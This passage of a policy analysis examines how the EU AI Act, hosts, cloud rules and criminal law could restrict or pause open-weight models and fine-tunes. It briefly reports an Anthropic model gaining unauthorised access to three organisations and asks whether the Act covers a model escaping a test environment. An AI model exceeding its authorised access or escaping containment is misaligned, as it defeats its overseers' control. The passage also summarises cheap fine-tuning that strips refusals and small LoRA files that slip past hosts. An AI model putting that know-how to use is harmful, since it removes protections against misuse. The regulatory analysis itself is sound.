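The main argument against it comes from the Act's definitions. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The developer of an unreleased model could therefore argue that it isn't yet the provider of anything the Commission can restrict. Uploading the weights plainly makes it a provider, but by then a restriction is almost useless.

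The rest of the Act fits this argument badly. A developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be months before release. That duty would achieve little if the Commission could not act until after release. The phrase "restrict the making available on the market" also naturally describes an order to hold back a model. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main training run, and expects developers to manage systemic risks from then on. When the powers took effect, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described them as including evaluation before release.

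The Commission's reading seems better for a model whose developer has notified the Commission about it and plans to release it in Europe. But the guidelines don't bind anyone outside the Commission, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, which raises the same problem.

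Internal use may sometimes bring an unreleased model under the Act. If a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model normally counts as being on the market. Purely internal processes can be exempt, but according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), systemic-risk models can't benefit from this exception. A developer whose European engineers already use an unreleased model of this kind in their work might therefore be its provider. A company that uses the model only in California could argue that it has put nothing into service in the EU.

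The Commission's position is much stronger when a developer launches a hosted version first and publishes the weights later. The Commission treats all versions a developer makes from one main training run as the same model, so once European customers can use the hosted version, the model is on the market. The Commission can then ask the developer to restrict it further by withholding the weights.

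There can be very little time to do this. Moonshot AI allowed eleven calendar days between launching Kimi K3 and its deadline for releasing the weights, which is shorter than the ten working days of an ordinary hearing. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 would barely have been enough. The Commission would have to rely on the exception for urgent cases, and it would need test results almost immediately.

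### What recall means once people have the weights

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall means getting a system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it.

The developer of an open model could comply with a withdrawal by deleting the files from its own pages, asking hosts to remove the copies it had uploaded and releasing no more versions. This would keep the model from some casual users. A recall would add very little, because the developer can't disable other people's copies. The developer could switch off its own hosted version, publish a warning and ask people to delete their copies. Fining a developer that had done all this would be hard, because a fine requires intent or negligence and nobody can comply with an impossible request.

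Article 93 also gives the Commission no power over those who only hold copies of a model. Requests under the article go to providers, and when a company uploads its model to someone else's repository, the Commission regards the company, not the repository, as the provider. Someone who has only downloaded the weights isn't a provider either.

The Commission would find it even harder to act against older open models. Developers generally have until August 2027 to comply if their models were on the market before August 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Until then, the Commission would struggle to identify a duty that such a developer had broken.

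### Weights that a foreign developer posts online

The Act can apply to a developer with no office in Europe. The Commission counts a model as placed on the EU market when the developer first uploads it to a public repository for direct download in the EU, even if the download is free. An American company that posts its weights on Hugging Face, where anyone in Europe can download them, has almost certainly placed the model on the EU market.

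The release must also be part of a commercial activity. That would cover a company that gives away a model to attract customers, but it might not cover a university group that publishes a model purely for research, or an anonymous hobbyist.

A foreign developer can also try to avoid the Act by excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU. If it does so "in a clear and unequivocal way" and another company then builds the model into a product for the European market, the Commission would treat the second company as the model's provider. A licence that excluded Europeans wouldn't be open source under the Act, but the developer wouldn't need the open-source exemption if the Act didn't apply to it.

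A developer facing a request from the Commission could badly weaken a pause by blocking European downloads, forbidding European use and publishing the model everywhere else. The model would legally be off the European market, but its weights would be public and people in Europe could get them from elsewhere. A developer with no European sales or property might ignore a fine.

### Case A under the Act

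The developer in case A trained its model with 5×10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's threshold. If it plans to release the weights in Europe, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so the open-source exemption does not apply. The developer should have notified the Commission around the start of training. Training took nearly five months, so the AI Office would have had more than four months' warning. Current laws in California and New York would have given those states no warning.

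If another company then reported that its own model had crossed a danger threshold, the AI Office could ask case A's developer for its hacking tests, test the model itself and seek a binding commitment to delay the release. If the developer refused, the Commission could request a restriction under Article 93. The developer could dispute the Commission's power to act before release, but a company with large European sales would take a serious risk by publishing the model before the dispute was settled.

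As under NTIA's approach, the other company's finding wouldn't be enough by itself, and the Commission would need evidence about case A's model. A pause in the EU would therefore consist of many separate decisions, each based on evidence about one model, though the Commission could make several at once. It has no power under these articles to declare a general halt that takes effect when one developer reports a danger, or to order developers to stop all training.

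The AI Office may also have too few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That could be enough to test two or three models quickly, especially with outside experts, but hardly a dozen.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission first used its enforcement powers on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their additional duties. Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered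 cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not say which companies had received the requests.

On 11 September, asked by a journalist about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

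In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the requests concerned the July hack of Hugging Face and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied.

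By early December, the Commission had announced no restriction, withdrawal or recall of any model, open or closed. This caution is deliberate, since the Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where those aren't enough. More than four months after the Hugging Face hack, its only known formal steps were requests for information. If it handled an open release at that pace, the weights would be public before it invoked Article 93.

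In 2026 the EU also amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to make the Act simpler to apply. The exemption for open models, the two-week notification rule, the recall power and the fines appear unchanged from the 2024 Act. The Commission's online text, current to 27 July 2026, labels the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and none are in Articles 52, 53, 92, 93 or 101.

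## Fine-tuners under the EU's one-third rule, 2025 to 2026

The Commission's power to have a model restricted or withdrawn applies only to providers, and a fine-tuner becomes a provider only by changing a model enough. Under the AI Act's preamble, fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new one, and the fine-tuner's duties should then cover only the changes. But no article of the Act sets a threshold for how much change is enough.

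### The gap in the Act

The legislature did write a rule for finished products in Article 25. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, such as a program that screens job applicants, becomes its provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that a system can move into a higher risk tier when somebody puts it to a new use. These tests are hard to apply to models because they depend partly on a system's intended purpose. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, points out that a general-purpose model has no intended purpose.

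Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (December 2025), describe two ways to read the Act. On the first reading, only the original developer can be a provider, and fine-tuners have no duties under the rules for models. On the second, some fine-tuners become providers of the models they have altered. They prefer the second because, under the first, an organisation could train a systemic-risk model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess or reduce the new risks. The original developer would have had no part in the training, and a chatbot isn't a high-risk system.

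The European Commission also chose the second reading in its July 2025 guidelines. It considers a fine-tuner a provider only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses computation as the indicator, so a change probably counts as significant if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

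The Commission gives several reasons for the one-third threshold. It expects a model retrained on that scale to behave differently enough to matter to regulators and to companies that build on it. The fine-tuner will also have used a lot of data, which may raise copyright questions. And if the original was a systemic-risk model, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk.

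The rule covers only fine-tuners who are independent of the original developer and place the altered model on the EU market. The threshold does not apply to a developer that retrains its own model, because it is already the provider of every version. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's interface, it can be unclear which of them made the change, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights. A fine-tuner of an open-weight model clearly controls its own copy.

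### The numbers for cases B and C

Developers often don't disclose how much computation they used to train a model. If a fine-tuner can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of a general threshold. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's own rough test for general-purpose models, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP.

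The start-up's run in case B took about 4.2×10^19 FLOP. If its 70-billion-parameter model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, that training took 6.3×10^24 FLOP, and the one-third threshold is 2.1×10^24 FLOP. The table shows how far the start-up's run falls below this threshold and both fallback figures, and how case C compares.

| Fine-tuning run | Computation added (FLOP) | One-third line (FLOP) | Result |
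|---|---|---|---|
| Case B, original computation known | 4.2×10^19 | 2.1×10^24 | 50,000 times below |
| Case B, unknown, systemic-risk original | 4.2×10^19 | 3.3×10^24 | About 80,000 times below |
| Case B, unknown, other original | 4.2×10^19 | 3.3×10^22 | About 800 times below |
| Case C, 40% of the original | 4×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 | 20% above |

If the original model's training compute is known, the start-up would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold, since the original developer used three times as many. That would take its eight rented chips about 21 years and cost about $2.9 million at $2 per chip-hour.

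The firm in case C crosses the one-third threshold after spending about $5.6 million. The EU would therefore treat it as a provider, although it would have fallen below SB 1047's $10 million minimum for fine-tuners.

A fine-tuner who knows that this 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3×10^24 FLOP to train can add 2.1×10^24 without becoming a provider. One who has no idea how much compute it took has to use the fallback figure and can add only 3.3×10^22, about 60 times less. That gives fine-tuners a good reason to estimate the training compute, which is easy if the developer has published the number of training tokens.

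### How the final rule became looser than the draft

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), published that April, had first proposed fixed limits. A fine-tuner of an ordinary general-purpose model would become a provider after adding about 3×10^21 FLOP, and a fine-tuner of a systemic-risk model would take on the heavier duties after adding about 3×10^24 FLOP. Case B would have been below these limits too, but the final rule lets fine-tuners of big models add much more compute before the duties apply. For the 70-billion-parameter example, it raised the limit more than 600-fold.

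The European Commission justified a relative threshold by pointing out that training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more computation. People who fine-tune large models would therefore reach a fixed limit sooner than people who make the same change to small ones.

That argument supports adjusting the limit for a model's size, but the rule also adjusts it for how much data the original model was trained on. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has a limit 7.5 times as high as a model of the same size trained on 2 trillion, even though fine-tuning either on the same data takes the same amount of compute.

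The effect is largest for the most capable models. If the developer in case A published its weights, a company fine-tuning them would become a provider only above a third of 5×10^25 FLOP, or about 1.7×10^25. It could use 1.5×10^25 FLOP, more than the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and still not become a provider. Officials would most want to stop this kind of run during a pause.

The Commission also dropped a second test from the final rule on fine-tuners. Under the draft, someone who fine-tuned a model below 10^25 FLOP would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if the original training and the fine-tuning together exceeded 10^25 and the fine-tuner could reasonably be expected to know the total. Hacker and Holweg approved of this test because it stopped companies from avoiding the duties by dividing development among themselves. Without it, three unrelated firms could nearly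 double a model's training computation by each adding 30% of the original amount in turn, and none would reach the one-third threshold.

### What a fine-tuner over the line must do

A fine-tuner of an ordinary general-purpose model has light duties. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. A fine-tuner outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. If the fine-tuner releases the altered model under an open-source licence, it can use the same exemptions as any other open developer.

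If the Commission has classified the original model as a systemic-risk model, it presumes that the altered model is one too. The fine-tuner must then notify the Commission and take on the other duties of a provider of a systemic-risk model. In the draft, the Commission expected the fine-tuner to assess the whole altered model afresh, using whatever information it could get about the original.

The firm in case C would probably have these duties even if the original model was just under the systemic-risk threshold. Once the firm becomes a provider, the Act's presumption about computation applies to its model, which has a combined total of 1.4×10^25 FLOP. The Commission could then ask the firm to restrict or withdraw the model, as it could with any other provider, although the dispute over acting before a release would arise here too.

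Notification might come too late to help, because the deadline is two weeks and case C's run takes about twelve days. A firm that already had 10,000 chips available could decide to start the run, then finish it and publish the weights before the deadline. But most firms would have to reserve the chips earlier, which would start the two-week period sooner.

### How many fine-tuners the rule affects

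The European Commission wrote that few modifications might meet its one-third criterion in 2025, and called the rule mainly forward-looking. The Commission added on its question-and-answer page about the guidelines that fine-tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

More fine-tuners may cross the one-third threshold as companies put more computation into the later stages of training. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that these stages may have accounted for 40% of the computation behind OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, or two-thirds as much as the first stage used. An outside firm that took a model that had completed only the first stage and trained it on a similar scale would be well over the threshold.

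The rule has not tightened since. None of the Digital Omnibus changes to the Act described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) concerns people who fine-tune general-purpose models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office explains in newer answers to companies' questions that a fine-tuner's obligations may depend on how much it modifies a model and how much control it has over the resulting system.

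### What a small fine-tune can change

In April 2025 the AI Office assumed that no existing fine-tune significantly changed a model's systemic risk. There was already good evidence that small fine-tunes could, at least by removing safeguards. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung reviewed that evidence in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford research group.

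Researchers cheaply undid the training that made Meta's Llama 2 refuse harmful requests, and the model kept most of its abilities. Another team used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-4, a closed model, to follow harmful instructions, and OpenAI's checks on the training data and the model's answers didn't detect this. A third study found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

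These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and safeguards may have improved since. But some recent open models, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, refuse so weakly that nobody needs fine-tuning to make them comply.

Small fine-tunes can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Davidson and others examined techniques for improving a finished model, including fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. Davidson and others expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

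For the 70-billion-parameter example, 1% of the original training compute is 6.3×10^22 FLOP, which costs about $87,000 and is 33 times less than the Commission's threshold for fine-tuners. If that compute brought a fivefold gain, the model would perform on that benchmark as if its developer had used about 3×10^25 FLOP, three times the systemic-risk threshold.

The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, since a gain on one benchmark doesn't make a model better at everything. Current models have also had a lot of this kind of training already, so there may be less left to gain. Case B's run is 1,500 times smaller than 1% of the original training. A run that small is probably better suited to removing refusals or teaching a narrow task than to raising a model's hacking skill from mediocre to expert.

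Hacker and Holweg warn against assuming that tiny fine-tuning runs are harmless. They cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which a little fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended, and on attacks that use small amounts of corrupted training data. A company could therefore make a model more dangerous without intending to or noticing.

Computation is a poor measure of this because it measures how much somebody trained a model but not what they taught it. Case B's FLOP count would be the same whether its 100 million tokens were medieval poetry or worked examples of network attacks.

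### Duties for fine-tuners

Regulating fine-tuners directly would let officials act against the person who made the dangerous change. Williams and colleagues considered duties ranging from registration to full safety testing, and proposed a test for who should have them. A fine-tuner would be covered only if the original model was already regulated and one of two things was true:

- The fine-tuner knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards.
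- The fine-tuner had some other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk.

Warning signs for the second condition would include a much higher score on dangerous tasks, a warning from the original developer or a large amount of computation. They suggest setting the computation figure very high at first, for example at 10% of the threshold for regulating original developers. In the EU, 10% of the systemic-risk threshold would be 10^24 FLOP. Anyone covered would have to register and show either that the change hadn't raised the risk too far or that they had dealt with the risk.

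This would cover much that the one-third rule misses. The start-up in case B would be covered if it deliberately stripped the safeguards from a regulated model, however little computation it used, but it would still be free to train the model on a neglected language.

The proposal has two gaps that have grown since March 2025. Its first condition excludes models that weren't regulated to begin with, although an efficient model below the EU's systemic-risk threshold may now be close to a dangerous level. The condition about safeguards does little when the original model has hardly any safeguards. Only the vaguer second condition would cover someone who added hacking skills to such a model.

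The number of people involved is the bigger problem. By early 2025 Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be altered versions of others. Testing even one in a thousand would mean testing more than 900 models, far too many for the AI Office's small evaluation unit.

Small companies would find the duties expensive, and some might ignore them because the chance of getting caught was low. Many would also lack the information to judge their own changes, although a fine-tuner with the weights can test its model more thoroughly than a customer using an interface. Williams and colleagues therefore recommended voluntary guidance and duties on original developers first, with rules for fine-tuners only if evidence of harm accumulated. At the time, they found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a fine-tuned model had caused harm.

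Other industries regulate people who alter someone else's product. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft must show that the whole aircraft is still safe with them, while minor changes get much lighter treatment. This approach is harder to apply to fine-tuners, because an aircraft modifier has a workshop and customers who insist on the certificate, while a fine-tuner may be an anonymous person who rents a chip and uploads the result.

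### Making the original developer plan for changes

The original developer is much easier to find than the people who fine-tune its model. A law could require the developer to fine-tune the model in the ways a criminal might, test the result, and leave a safety margin before release. The EU already does this in part. The European Commission makes large fine-tuners responsible because the original developer couldn't have foreseen such large changes, which implies that the developer of a systemic-risk model should consider smaller changes.

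This duty is probably the most useful one for a pause because it applies while one company still holds the files. If testers found that $87,000 of extra training pushed case A's model over a danger threshold, the AI Office would have a strong reason to ask the developer to delay the release. SB 1047 would have worked similarly.

The one-third rule can't work perfectly. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for estimating in advance the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. A developer can test the changes it thinks of, but someone else may make a change it hasn't tested.

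Most of the other duties proposed for original developers depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A company can screen the customers who fine-tune its hosted model, watch what they do and cut them off. Williams and colleagues concede that many of these measures would be impractical for open models. They also warn that a company could avoid rules that applied only to original developers by having a separate subsidiary do the prohibited training.

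The developer of an open model can still restrict fine-tuning in its licence. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests such terms for commercial models, along with a promise by the fine-tuner to cover any fine the developer incurs because of the changes. It warns, however, that an open model with these terms could lose its exemption under the Act. Systemic-risk models don't qualify for that exemption, so the risk shouldn't deter their developers. Developers would find it hard to enforce the terms against fine-tuners they don't know.

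### Judging the change by its risk

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add a second test. They were responding to the April draft, but their objection applies equally to the final rule. Every fine-tuner would carry out a "consequence scan", a short structured review of what could go wrong because of the change. A fine-tuner that found a major risk would be a provider, however little computation it had used. Removing safeguards by altering a model's weights would usually count as a major risk, unlike training on ordinary, well-chosen industrial data.

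This better describes what regulators care about, but it relies on the fine-tuner to do the scan. A careful company would learn something from it, while a criminal would skip it and an optimistic start-up might find no major risks. Regulators would also struggle to fine someone for misjudging a standard as loose as "major risk".

Officials could measure the change themselves. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe comparing either the original and altered models' abilities across a range of tasks or their answers to the same questions. They don't say how big a difference should count, which they regard as a legal and political choice. Testing is slower and more expensive than counting FLOP, but for open models the tester can download both versions and doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

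If a hacking scare prompted the pause, the Commission could test only for hacking ability. It could choose a set of hacking tasks and a threshold score, and treat any fine-tune that lifts a model above that score as a significant change. Most fine-tuned models would score far below it. However, a capability test can't stop a training run, because nobody knows the score until the model exists. It can only stop the fine-tuner from publishing the model.

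### Liability after the harm

The last option is to let victims sue. EU countries have until December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive that explicitly covers software, including AI. Under it, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer and can be liable for defects in the part they changed. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should automatically count as a new manufacturer under the directive.

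If courts took that approach and also adopted the Commission's one-third line, nearly all fine-tuners would escape this kind of liability, though they would still face ordinary negligence claims under national law. This gives Hacker and Holweg another reason to want a test that includes risk.

Open weights make it easier to find out who caused the harm in such a lawsuit, because an expert can run the original model and see whether it produces the same dangerous output. If it doesn't, the fine-tuner is probably at fault. The original will usually still be available to test, since nobody can recall it.

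Courts can enforce liability without inspectors, and it places little burden on harmless fine-tuners. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, so a company whose network was ruined by an AI-assisted attack would have to rely on national law. The victim would also have to identify the fine-tuner, who might have no money. A court can award damages only after the harm, so although the threat of a lawsuit might make a well-known firm more careful during a pause, it couldn't stop a determined fine-tuner.

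### What the Commission could change in time

The European Commission could widen its own rule faster than the EU could pass a new law. Its guidelines already make a significant change in capabilities or systemic risk the underlying test, with the one-third figure only as an indicator. The Commission could therefore argue today that a small fine-tune that adds serious hacking skills makes the fine-tuner a provider. But the fine-tuner would have a good defense, because the Commission has told the public that fine-tuners become providers "specifically" when they exceed one-third. It would struggle to justify fining someone who relied on that statement.

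The Commission would do better to amend the guidelines first. The originals took just under three months from the start of the public consultation to adoption, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states had to vote on them. An amendment adding one hacking test could be quicker, particularly if the Commission drafted it before a trigger occurred. The guidelines would still not bind the Court of Justice, which might think the Commission had interpreted the Act too broadly.

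Even a wider rule would apply only to people who put a fine-tuned model on the EU market as part of a commercial activity. It would give the Commission power over companies like the start-up in case B if they published a dangerous model. A criminal who fine-tunes a model at home and keeps it has placed nothing on the market, so these rules would give the Commission no power over that person at any threshold.

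## Reaching fine-tuners through hosts, cloud providers and criminal law, 2024 to 2026

A government that struggles to regulate fine-tuners directly can pressure the hosts and cloud providers they depend on. The start-up in case B downloads a 70-billion-parameter model from a host, rents eight chips from a cloud provider for an afternoon and may upload the result to a host. Those companies are much easier to find than the start-up. A government can also make it a crime to create or keep certain fine-tuned models, even for someone working alone at home.

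### What hosts can remove

A host can delete a model, hide it or close the uploader's account. Hugging Face also lets uploaders require people to request access before downloading a model. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, notes that the company says it removes models that breach its policies, but that users have reportedly still uploaded harmful ones, including some that generate sexual material of people without their consent.

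US law gives a host little reason to remove a model merely because it is dangerous. Copyright law encourages hosts to take down infringing files, but a developer that releases a model under the MIT licence lets everyone copy and alter it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't cover the models that make them.

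Australia has written rules specifically for hosts of AI models. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) took effect on 22 December 2024 and applies to services offered to people in Australia, wherever the company is based. It covers any "model distribution platform", meaning a service that lets users upload machine-learning models and has making models available as one of its purposes. The platform must:

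- require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people will use their models to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material
- enforce that term when it learns of a breach, and be ready to show a court what it did
- take appropriate action when it learns that someone has used a hosted model for such material, for example by limiting access to the model
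- run systems that deter and disrupt attempts to use the service for such material.

What counts as appropriate depends on the seriousness of the risk and on the service's scale and reach. An earlier draft also included duties on staffing, safety research and design reviews for these platforms, but eSafety dropped them after hearing that some were disproportionate and infeasible, according to its *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024).

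The standard would be of limited use in a pause that began with a hacking scare. Pro-terror material includes instructions for a terrorist act, so a host might have to restrict a model that someone had used to plan a bombing. But the standard doesn't cover general hacking skill, and the duty to restrict a model begins only when the host learns of misuse. If the start-up in case B uploaded a model with new hacking skills, it would have to consider only the risks of child abuse and terrorist material.

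Within that narrow field, the standard has already affected fine-tuners. In November 2025, eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance. Australians had downloaded models from hosts like Hugging Face and used them to make abuse images, some of real children. The new terms require all account holders to take steps to prevent such misuse, so an Australian rule has in effect placed a contractual duty on fine-tuners in other countries. If Hugging Face fails to enforce the terms, the regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

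### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to nearly all online services since February 2024, has no special rule for AI models. It protects a host from liability for illegal content that users upload, as long as the host acts quickly once it knows about the content. Anyone can notify a host of content they believe is illegal. Courts and national authorities can order a host to remove content if some other law gives them that power, and the host must tell them what it has done. Regulators can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act.

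Content is illegal under the act only if it breaks another EU or national law, so the act can't be used to remove case B's model unless another law already forbids the model. If the Commission made a developer withdraw an open model under the AI Act, a host that knew about the withdrawal and kept distributing copies would be taking a legal risk, although it is unclear whether a copy uploaded by someone else would count as illegal content.

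If the EU banned a class of models, the Digital Services Act would quickly extend the ban to every host that serves Europeans. But governments can't use the act to require hosts to search everything they store, so someone would usually have to find and report the banned models. A host that removes a model must also tell the uploader why, and the uploader can challenge the removal. Hugging Face's rules include the act's dispute procedure, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

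### Large files, mirrors and small add-ons

In 2025 GitHub and eSafety, the Australian regulator, disagreed about whether GitHub was a model distribution platform. In emails included in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), GitHub argued that models are too big for its service. It blocks ordinary files larger than 100 MiB, and its separate service for large files has limits of 2 to 5 GiB.

A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes, so a user would have to split it into at least 27 files of up to 5 GiB each. The regulator replied that users can do this, and that the standard's only test is whether a service allows uploads, even if it is poorly suited to them. It also considered supporting code and documentation to be part of a model.

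GitHub answered that it couldn't detect anyone misusing the models because it doesn't run them. Any host can see a model's file and description, but once someone has downloaded the file, the host learns about misuse only if somebody reports it. A host could test models when users upload them, but a big host receives far too many to test them all thoroughly.

The regulator also gave GitHub an example of how a removal can fail. Research had linked Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, to child abuse images, in its training data and in what people made with it. The regulator wrote that the original might have been removed from GitHub, but that "the same or substantially the same model" was still available there. A host can block exact copies automatically by comparing digital fingerprints, but changing even one parameter gives the file a new fingerprint.

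The biggest models are easier to restrict because few people own enough hardware to run them. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte, so holding it in memory takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people would have to rent these chips, and NTIA expected takedown requests to work better for models that depend on commercial data centres. People can still share the file by BitTorrent, but most who receive it won't be able to run it without a company's help.

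Case B is much harder, because a fine-tuner needn't publish the whole model. LoRA, a popular method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust them. For a 70-billion-parameter model with a typical design, a small LoRA add-on contains about 16 million numbers and takes up roughly 33 megabytes. That is well within GitHub's limit for ordinary files, and many email services would accept it after compression or in two parts. Anyone who has the original model can apply the add-on in minutes. The original may be legal and available from dozens of sites, so a host would have to recognise the small file as the dangerous part.

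### Cloud providers and their foreign customers

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, proposed in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain training runs. KYC stands for "know your customer", the checks that banks make to prevent money laundering.

Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider would have had to file a report if it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. Knowledge would have included awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't have escaped the duty by deliberately not looking.

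The proposal was still unfinished in May 2026. It implemented an executive order from January 2021 and part of Biden's October 2023 order on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the legal basis for the duty to report training. He had signed the 2021 order himself, so the Commerce Department could probably still complete the identity checks under it, but would need a new legal basis for the reports.

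The U.S. Department of Commerce tried a different approach in January 2025. Its *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) added Red Flag 28 to the department's list of "red flags", warning signs that should make an exporter ask questions before going ahead with a deal. The new flag concerned cloud providers that help train a model whose weights would be subject to export controls. If the customer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside a short list of countries, the department saw a substantial risk that the customer would send the finished weights abroad without a licence.

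Under Red Flag 28, part of the now-defunct Diffusion Rule, a cloud provider was supposed to ask whether a customer planned to export the model it trained. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the warning risked being treated as having aided and abetted an illegal export. This made it responsible for what a customer did with the weights after training, which is unusual for a company that only rents out chips.

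Neither measure would have affected case B. The rules on foreign customers don't apply if the start-up is American, and if it is foreign, its training run is far too small to trigger the cloud reports. Biden's order initially set the same 10^26 threshold for those reports as for developers' own reports, about 2.4 million times what case B uses. Red Flag 28 covered only controlled weights, and the Diffusion Rule exempted published models like the one the start-up began with.

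### Whether anyone would notice case B

In case B, the provider would see only a customer renting eight chips for an afternoon, about 29 chip-hours. Many ordinary jobs look like that, such as testing a chatbot for a day or processing a batch of medical scans. Unless the provider inspects the customer's files, it has no obvious way to tell that the job is fine-tuning, let alone what the start-up is teaching the model.

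Lowering the reporting threshold wouldn't solve this. A provider with 100,000 chips can sell 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If customers used all of them for jobs the size of case B, the provider would have to file about 82,000 reports a day, nearly all of them about harmless work. A provider could report the handful of jobs as big as case C by hand.

The chances are better if the start-up uses a managed service, where the provider runs the fine-tuning and can scan the training data for, say, worked examples of network attacks. OpenAI failed to catch researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, which suggests that such scans are easy to fool. A start-up that wanted privacy could also rent plain chips from another company.

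Identity checks would mainly help after the fact. If a dangerous fine-tune appeared online and investigators suspected a particular company, rental records could show that it had rented chips in the relevant week. The records would be less useful if investigators had no suspect, because thousands of customers would have rented chips that week.

None of this applies to people who own their hardware. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen shrinks the 70-billion-parameter model to 35 gigabytes, which fits on a single workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. If the card performs 5×10^13 useful operations a second, an eighth of the speed assumed for a data-centre chip, it would finish case B's training in about ten days. A 400-watt card would use roughly 93 kilowatt-hours in that time, about as much as an average American home uses in three days. No host, cloud provider or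 electricity company would notice anything unusual.

### Making it a crime to hold a model

Criminal law can cover someone who fine-tunes a model at home, and Britain has the clearest example. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, which is broad enough to include model weights or a 33-megabyte add-on. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

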